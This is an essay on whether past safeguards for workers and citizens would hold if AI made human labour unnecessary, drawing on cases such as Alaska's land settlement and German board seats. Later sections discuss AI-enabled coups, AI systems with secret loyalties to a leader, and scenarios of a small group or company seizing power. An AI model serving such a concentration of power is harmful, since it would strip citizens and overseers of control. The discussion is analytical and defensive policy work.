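Alaska Natives turned a brief period of leverage that began in the 1960s into permanent ownership, although they were not losing work to machines. They had never signed away their land, and the new state of Alaska was claiming large parts of it. In 1966 the US interior secretary, Stewart Udall, began to freeze land transfers. Oil companies then found a huge oilfield at Prudhoe Bay, on the Arctic coast. The oil was worthless without a pipeline, and according to the National Park Service's *Alaska Subsistence*, the Interior Department refused to allow one until the government dealt with Native claims. The oil companies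 therefore had a strong reason to want a settlement.

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act, which Congress passed in December 1971, gave Alaska Natives 44 million acres and $962.5 million. The Bureau of Indian Affairs described it as the largest such transfer of land to Native Americans in US history. In return, they gave up their claims to the rest of Alaska, for which the money came to about $3 an acre. The Act also ended their aboriginal hunting and fishing rights, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act*. Some who had lobbied for the law called it a compromise that at least ended gruelling negotiations, Estus reports in *Alaska's 1971 treaty no cause for celebration*.

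The land and most of the money went to new regional and village corporations, with Alaska Natives as shareholders. Congress originally barred them from selling their shares until 1991, but later extended the ban until a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Without the ban, people who needed cash might have sold to outsiders within a few years. The corporations must also share 70% of their income from timber and minerals with one another, so a region without oil still gets some income.

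### Alaska's dividend and Norway's fund

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into it, and politicians can't spend the principal. Since 1982 the fund's earnings have paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

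Alaska's constitution protects the state's oil fund but not the dividend it pays residents. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. When oil revenue collapsed in 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half anyway, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. The state now withdraws about 5% of the fund's average value each year and divides it between dividends and services, so a larger dividend leaves less for services such as schools. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one, but it bought less than a third as much.

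Norway puts the state's oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad and pays no dividends to citizens. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule that, over time, they should spend only the fund's expected return, which was first set at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. This spending covers roughly a quarter of the national budget. Parliament could abandon the rule by a simple majority, but most parties support it, and Norway had strong institutions before it had oil.

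Norway's fund also faces pressure over what it owns. In November 2025, parliament suspended the fund's ethical rules for selling shares, partly because the government feared the rules might force the fund to sell its stakes in large American technology companies. Those stakes had become too big a part of the fund for Norway to give up easily.

### Board seats in German companies

German workers can influence their companies' decisions about technology through seats on supervisory boards. In 1951, after more than 90% of the steelworkers and miners who voted backed a strike, parliament gave workers half the seats in coal and steel companies. Later laws gave workers a third of the seats in other companies with more than 500 employees, and half in those with more than 2,000, where the shareholders' side has the tie-breaking vote.

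In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining measured the effects of giving workers a third of board seats. Until 1994, even small stock corporations had to do this. A reform then exempted new ones with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones had to keep their worker directors. The economists compared companies founded just before and just after the reform, and accounted for general trends using a type of company it didn't affect.

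Worker directors did not raise wages or win workers a larger share of profits. Companies that had them invested more, outsourced less and owned more capital per worker, contrary to critics' predictions that worker directors would drive investors away. Workers held only a third of the votes, so the other directors could always outvote them. The results may not apply to large companies where workers have half the seats.

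### How American farms got electricity

In the mid-1930s, about one American farm in ten had electricity from a power line. Power companies thought lines to scattered farms would never be profitable. President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935, and Congress made it permanent in 1936. The agency lent money at low interest to cooperatives that farmers formed themselves. Each member typically paid $5 to join and had one vote for the board, however much electricity they used. By the mid-1950s, more than nine farms in ten had power.

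Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback (2015) followed counties through the 1930s and found that the electrification loans raised crop output and helped keep land values from falling. Farmers repaid nearly all the money. Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini (2020) found that rural counties that got electricity early kept growing faster for decades after the whole country had it, so counties that got it late were at a lasting disadvantage.

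Farmers had almost no leverage over power companies that didn't want them as customers, but they had much more in Congress, where rural areas were overrepresented. The electric cooperatives still exist, though members rarely use their control. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which supports local ownership, found in 2016 that most of the cooperatives had turnout below 10% in board elections.

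### Help for workers who had already lost their jobs

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. It offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits, but workers first had to show that trade was to blame, so people who had lost their jobs to machines did not qualify. Three coworkers, a union or the employer could petition the Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether the group was eligible.

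The programme reached few people, and in areas hit by Chinese imports it provided only a tiny part of the extra government payments.

The workers the program did reach seem to have gained. Groups of workers were assigned to investigators almost at random, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Benjamin Hyman (2018) used this to compare 300,000 otherwise similar workers. Approval raised a worker's total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants earned less after four years than similar unemployed people. Hyman's comparison is more convincing, because the participants in the 2012 evaluation had chosen retraining and may have had worse prospects to begin with.

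Congress let the programme lapse in July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped approving new groups. Its potential users were spread across thousands of workplaces, and most didn't know they would ever need it.

### Why competing firms may automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competition can lead firms to replace more workers than is good even for their own profits. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings. The worker then has less to spend, and that loss is shared by every firm in the market. In their model, each firm chooses:

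Share of tasks automated = (saving per task − lost spending per task ÷ number of firms) ÷ integration cost

Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI costs 30, so the firm saves 70 by replacing the worker. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and people spend half their income in this market, so each replacement cuts spending there by 35. Split among seven equal firms, that is a loss of only 5 each. The integration cost reflects how quickly tasks get harder to automate. If it is 100, every firm automates 65% of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would count the full loss of 35 and automate only 35% of their tasks.

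Automating 35% of tasks would raise profits by about 6 for each original worker, while automating 65% would raise them by less than 2. Workers would also be worse off at 65%, since more of them would lose their jobs. Yet a firm that held back alone would give up the savings from further automation and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs. The problem grows with the number of firms, and a monopolist wouldn't have it.

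The table applies the model to several policies, using the same numbers.

| Policy | Share firms automate | Most profitable share for all firms together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive all the profits | 61% | 35% |
| Retraining lets displaced workers recover 70% of lost income | 68% | 55% |
| Tax of 30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

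A basic income adds the same amount to spending whether or not a firm automates, and a profit tax takes the same percentage either way, so neither changes the firm's choice. Retraining narrows the gap, mainly by making automation less harmful. An agreement among the seven firms would close the gap if they all kept to it, but each would gain by cheating. Only the tax on automation closes the gap, because it charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates.

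These results are about how much firms automate, so a basic income could still keep people out of poverty. A payment that went only to displaced workers would narrow the gap, as retraining does. The model covers a single market, assumes in its basic version that owners spend none of their profits there, and leaves out the benefit of cheaper goods. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest testing the model by looking for industries where profits fall as firms lay people off, but they acknowledge that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to show this clearly.

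### Taxing AI, owning it and bargaining over it

AI companies usually charge by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to that price and paying it to the government of the country where people use the model. Kenya, for example, would get revenue from Kenyans' use of an American model. Data centre operators would check the token counts. If they couldn't check them, they would apply a typical rate for that kind of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the model.

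Irwin and colleagues want to tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its claims handlers with AI would therefore pay no tax, and the tax would do little about the layoffs in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. Irwin and colleagues also treat models that people run on their own computers as an unsolved problem. Because AI prices are falling quickly, a percentage tax would raise less and less money unless people used much more AI.

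Public ownership would give people a claim on AI profits regardless of how much they used AI. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that large companies give shares worth 2.5% of their value each year to a fund for all American adults. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but it promised to vote with the company's board on most matters, and citizens get no dividend from the stake.

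A national fund would have to be enormous to replace people's wages. If the United States had a $1 trillion fund and spent 3% of it annually, as Norway does, each American would get less than $90 a year. Alaska can pay more because its fund holds over $100,000 per resident. Governments could instead own computing power and guarantee people access to it, as the rural cooperatives did with electricity. But power lines last for decades, while AI chips are out of date within a few years, so the public would have to keep paying for new chips.

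Some unions have already bargained over AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood writers won a rule that studios can't make them use AI or treat its output as a writer's work. Hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas won $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, severance like this narrows the gap by making layoffs more expensive and giving displaced workers money to spend.

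German law requires employers to get the agreement of the works council, a body that employees elect, before they install technology that can monitor staff. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense. But fewer than half of German workers have a works council, and most private-sector workers in the United States have no union to bargain for them.

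### Does it help to bargain early?

The Pacific dockworkers and Alaska Natives both bargained while someone urgently needed their consent, and they got far more than most workers who applied for Trade Adjustment Assistance after losing their jobs. American rail workers had a similar experience to the dockworkers in 1970, when Congress let railways hand their passenger trains to a new company, Amtrak. The same law required the railways to protect their staff, and displaced workers could get full pay for up to six years.

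But a group can sometimes bargain successfully after the technology arrives. By 1963, diesel engines had left railway firemen with no fires to tend, and an arbitration board ruled that the railways needed only a tenth of the firemen's jobs on freight and yard trains. Firemen with ten years' service still kept their jobs for life, because a rail strike could stop much of the economy. The remaining Pacific dockworkers could likewise still close the ports when they got their second guarantee in 1972, after containers had cut their hours. It was slightly more generous than the first, at 36 hours' pay a week, and even B-men got 18.

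Strong bargaining power is not always enough either. London's newspaper printers could stop a paper from coming out at a few hours' notice. But in 1986 Rupert Murdoch moved his newspapers to a new plant at Wapping, which he had secretly prepared to run without the printers, and about 5,500 people lost their jobs.

These cases are fairly weak evidence that timing itself matters. They are well known largely because they ended in a famous deal or defeat, and groups that bargained early and got little are harder to find. Well-organised groups are also more likely both to bargain early and to do well whenever they bargain. The cases better support a narrower claim, that the terms depend on what a group can withhold when it signs. But even that doesn't explain rural electrification, which farmers won with votes.

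Early deals also risk excluding people, because those who negotiate them decide who belongs to the group. The 1960 agreement left out B-men, who couldn't vote on it. Alaska Natives born after 18 December 1971 got no shares of their own under the original settlement. Some have since inherited shares or received them after their corporation's shareholders voted to include them, but many still have none.

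## Would these safeguards hold if institutions no longer needed people's work?

American railway firemen kept their jobs for life because a strike could stop the trains, and the Pacific dockworkers got a guaranteed income because they could close the ports. If AI systems had been able to run the trains and load the ships, neither group could have won much by refusing to work. The same objection applies to many other safeguards. It has four premises:

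1. Groups mostly won and kept their safeguards while somebody needed them.
2. The safeguards worked because of that need.
3. Advanced AI would end the need.
4. Nothing else would protect people as well.

If all four are true, past safeguards are a poor guide to a world where AI does most of the work.

Most of the groups that succeeded had something other people needed, but often it wasn't their work. Oil companies never needed Alaska Natives' labour, but they couldn't build a pipeline until the government settled Native land claims. American farmers got electricity mainly because politicians wanted their votes, and AI can't cast people's votes even if it can do their jobs.

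Studying groups whose work has mattered very little is one way to test whether safeguards depend on institutions needing people's work. Nobody can directly test whether AI will end that need, because governments and employers still need most people today.

### Pensioners, cotton workers and Kuwaitis

Most pensioners have stopped working, yet governments treat them carefully. Britain froze most working-age benefits from 2016 to 2020 but kept raising the state pension by at least 2.5% a year. In July 2024 a new Labour government took a winter heating payment of up to £300 away from about 10 million pensioners. Less than a year later, it agreed to restore the payment to pensioners with incomes of up to £35,000, which covered most of them.

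Pensioners vote more than younger people and have large organisations to lobby for them. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that older Americans were once less politically active than younger ones, but became more active as Social Security, the federal pension, grew. The pension gave them something to defend and more time and money to do it.

Pensioners are the best evidence against the objection, but they have support that a whole population without work would lack. Workers pay for much of pensioners' income, partly because they expect to grow old themselves and would otherwise have to support their parents. The owners of an AI company have no similar reason to expect to live on a basic income one day.

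Cotton workers in the American South lost their value to employers between 1950 and 1970, as the share of the US crop picked by machine rose from less than a tenth to nearly all of it. Before that, many planters gave loyal workers credit, medical care and some protection from the police and from violent neighbours. Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie (1999), in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, argue that planters did this to keep workers from leaving. Federal welfare would have left workers better off if they quit, so planters opposed it, and southern members of Congress were powerful enough to weaken or block it.

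Once planters had machines, they had less reason to protect workers but also less reason to block federal help for them. Alston and Ferrie think this is partly why Congress could expand welfare in the 1960s. The civil rights movement and the Democrats' 1964 landslide also helped, so mechanization was probably only one cause.

The new protection came with setbacks. In late 1962, soon after Black residents began trying to register to vote, officials in Leflore County, Mississippi, stopped handing out federal food that more than 20,000 people relied on in winter. They started again only after the federal government pressured them.

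Planters no longer needed these workers, but other people did. Millions of Black southerners moved to cities in the North and West, where factories were hiring and politicians wanted their votes. If AI replaced workers everywhere at once, displaced workers would have nowhere to move where their work was still needed.

Kuwaitis live largely on income they don't produce. Oil pays for free health care and education, citizens pay no income tax, and most of those with jobs work for the state. They also had the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years. Most citizens kept their benefits, but the government then revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, who had no parliament to take their side. Many of them were women who had gained citizenship by marrying Kuwaitis.

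Kuwait's history fits the objection quite well. Before oil, the ruling family relied on merchants for money, and in 1938 the merchants made the ruler accept an elected council, but he dissolved it within months. Jill Crystal argues in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that oil later let the rulers buy the merchants out of politics with a share of the wealth. The emir suspended parliament in 1986. In 1990, when Iraq had occupied the country and the ruling family needed its citizens' support, the family promised to restore parliament.

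But the people whose work Kuwait needs most have even less influence. Foreigners make up about two-thirds of the population and do most of the private-sector work. They can't vote, and employers can usually replace one foreign worker with another. Being needed as a group doesn't give workers much leverage if each of them is easy to replace. AI could make many other workers just as easy to replace, even while employers still hire plenty of them.

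### Who would enforce people's rights?

People with little leverage of their own rely on judges, officials and police officers to enforce their rights. The people in these jobs can also refuse an unlawful order. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end it. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. It said the lawmakers could act so quickly because citizens had resisted and because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

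In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a leader who could replace soldiers, civil servants and workers with AI systems loyal only to him wouldn't need human supporters for a coup, and that strikes against him might achieve nothing. Pensioners could therefore lose their protection too, even though nobody needed their work before.

AI could also make enforcement more reliable. A soldier may obey an illegal order because he fears prison, but that threat would have no effect on an AI system trained to reject such orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend clear rules on how governments and AI companies may use AI, and audits to find systems with secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures would be much easier to introduce while governments still depend on officials who can insist on them.

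### Would ownership and votes be enough?

The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic about people without work. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by software copies of human brains, he compares ordinary humans to today's retirees. Workers could rob retirees but rarely do, partly because the same property laws protect the workers. If AI systems or their owners relied on those laws too, people might live well on what they own.

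That wouldn't help people who own very little. Herbst (2026), in *Fourteen to One*, reports that on Anthropic's first day of trading in November, about 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion. The poorest third of American households, about 45 million of them, had a combined net worth of $432 billion, an average of $9,600 each. Some of these households have more debt than savings, which lowers the total, but few could live on their investments. Most people in poor countries own no shares in AI companies.

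A public fund could spread ownership more widely. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of influence in one system spreads to others, and that property depends on a government willing to enforce it. When Kuwait revoked some people's citizenship, they quickly lost their claim on the state's wealth.

People can also vote, but 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Where elections are fair, AI might help voters. The economist Lionel Page suggests they could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements. Most voters now lack the time and expertise to do this. Page's *AI and democracy* (2026) also describes a bad scenario, in which AI helps a state watch its citizens much as in Orwell's *1984*.

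David Altman's *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) describes political groups that use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. A signature requirement partly tests whether enough people care about a proposal to work for it, and it tests this less well if AI does the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to give people less control as politicians come to rely on AI.

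### Could AI warn people in time?

In a 2025 comment on the gradual disempowerment paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that people would lose influence gradually if developers could cheaply make AI systems do what their users intend. Anyone could then ask a trustworthy AI adviser whether a decision would later reduce their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, because competition can lead people to a result none of them wants. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's automation model, this could happen even with perfect advice. The firms would all earn more if they all automated less, but an honest adviser would still tell each one to automate further, because that is its most profitable choice whatever the others do.

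Good advice would help more if it went to people who could act together. An AI adviser could explain to voters that a tax on automation would solve the firms' problem, and could help them draft the law. Greenblatt's argument is therefore fairly convincing while governments still respond to voters, but would be less so if they stopped.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also says AI needs "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes" (quoted in Lovely, 2026, *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*). Lovely objects that companies like Amodei's are trying to replace human workers, and that nobody voted for this.

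Recent US policy gives companies a lot of freedom. On 29 September 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts on AI's future, and 75% expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state.

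But in June the US government took only one evening to stop a leading company from offering its best models. The government clearly has power over AI companies for now. It is harder to know whether it would use that power for its citizens if it relied on the companies for revenue, defence and advice.

### Could a small group seize power first?

Greenblatt worries more about people using AI to grab power than about a gradual loss of influence. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which Forethought published in November 2026, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

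The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. If there is a 50% chance that both happen, the risk from this scenario is about 12%. nonplus also gives wide ranges and relies on personal guesses, partly combined in a simple model. Nobody can check these guesses against past cases, because nothing like this has happened.

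Most of the risk in the estimate involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes through the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice and stop that leader.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, takes the danger from companies more seriously. The leading companies are currently within months of one another, so none has a large advantage. But if AI greatly sped up AI research, one company could pull far ahead, at a time when armies and police forces already depended on AI for protection from other people's AI.

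A coup and a gradual loss of influence call for partly different safeguards. Dividends and retraining would do little to stop a president with a personally loyal robot army, and insurance claims handlers whose strikes no longer work would get little help from audits of military AI. Audits are also harder for countries that don't develop frontier AI, because they can't inspect a foreign company's models unless the company agrees.

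However, gradual erosion would make a coup easier. South Korean soldiers could stall because the president had no one else to send. If AI had already replaced most soldiers and officials for ordinary reasons such as cost, a later president could take advantage of that without having planned it. So it makes sense to protect people's role in enforcing the law, whether gradual erosion or a coup turns out to be the greater danger.

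### Does using AI protect people or make them dependent?

If everyone had their own powerful AI, they could use it to defend their interests. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, considers how this might work but doesn't expect it to happen automatically. He thinks that once superintelligence exists, people will keep their civil liberties only if those who control it allow them to. He also warns that spreading such AI widely could increase catastrophic risks from competition, and he would prefer to pause frontier development.

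For today's AI, much depends on whether people could manage without it. Polish doctors seem to have become worse at spotting growths during colonoscopies without AI after they began using it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that the share of unaided examinations in which doctors detected a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The clinics had also become busier, which may explain part of the drop.

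How people use AI also matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. Students who used an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower in an exam without AI than students who had practised without a chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers scored about the same as those without a chatbot.

People who don't use AI can preserve skills and independent judgement that others may need. Suppose three doctors check a scan separately and follow the majority. If each is wrong one time in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong about 3% of the time. If all three follow the same AI, which is also wrong one time in ten, they will be wrong 10% of the time.

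But a doctor who avoids AI gets little of that benefit and may lose patients to faster colleagues. If a hospital wants some doctors to keep working without AI, it will probably have to pay them to do so. The US Naval Academy made a similar choice in 2015, when it went back to teaching officers to navigate by the stars in case satellite navigation failed.

Groups can sometimes refuse a technology more easily than individuals can. The Amish, a Christian people of about 400,000 in North America, decide as communities which technologies to accept, so members face less pressure to keep up with their neighbours. They have kept a lot of control over their own lives, but they still need outside customers and courts willing to protect them. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. The Amish have far less influence over the society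 around them, so their example is better evidence that a group can stay independent than that it can keep its leverage.

### How could people notice the change early?

Wages and voter turnout could stay high even as institutions needed people less, so better warning signs would be useful. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that the process is "gradual" only compared with a sudden takeover. Some of these measures might therefore be too slow.

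Governments could track how much of their tax revenue comes from work. In rich countries, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue, and most of that comes from pay. A steady fall in the share from work would suggest that the state relied less on its people, although an ageing population or a tax cut could also cause one. The figure would not show whether soldiers and officials were being replaced. It would also be less useful in many poorer countries, where governments rely more on taxes on sales and trade.

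Success rates in appeals only partly show whether people can still make institutions correct their mistakes. If a benefits agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions, 100 people appeal and 70 win, the success rate is 70%, but 93% of the mistakes remain. A falling rate could mean that appeals are becoming less effective or that the agency is making better decisions. Independent reviewers could tell the difference by rechecking a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody appealed, but they would still miss harsh rules that the agency applied correctly.

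Researchers could regularly check whether governments respond to poorer voters, using the methods of Gilens and his critics. However, middle-income and rich majorities disagreed on only about eight proposals a year in Branham and colleagues' data, so a change could take many years to detect. Including state and city policies would speed this up. The measure would miss proposals that never reached a vote or an opinion poll, and it couldn't show whether AI had persuaded poorer voters to want what richer people wanted.

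An institution such as a customs office could test how hard it is to switch AI suppliers by using its second supplier for one week a year and recording the delays and expense. This test would miss weaknesses that both suppliers share. If both were American, the US government could stop them with one order. They may also need the same chips, because Nvidia dominates that market. The office should therefore also spend a day working without AI.

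None of these measures would give much warning of a coup. To get that warning, a parliament could ask how many people would have to cooperate for the government to carry out an illegal order, such as one to arrest the opposition. That number could fall from thousands to a handful while tax revenue, appeals, policy and the cost of switching suppliers all stayed the same.
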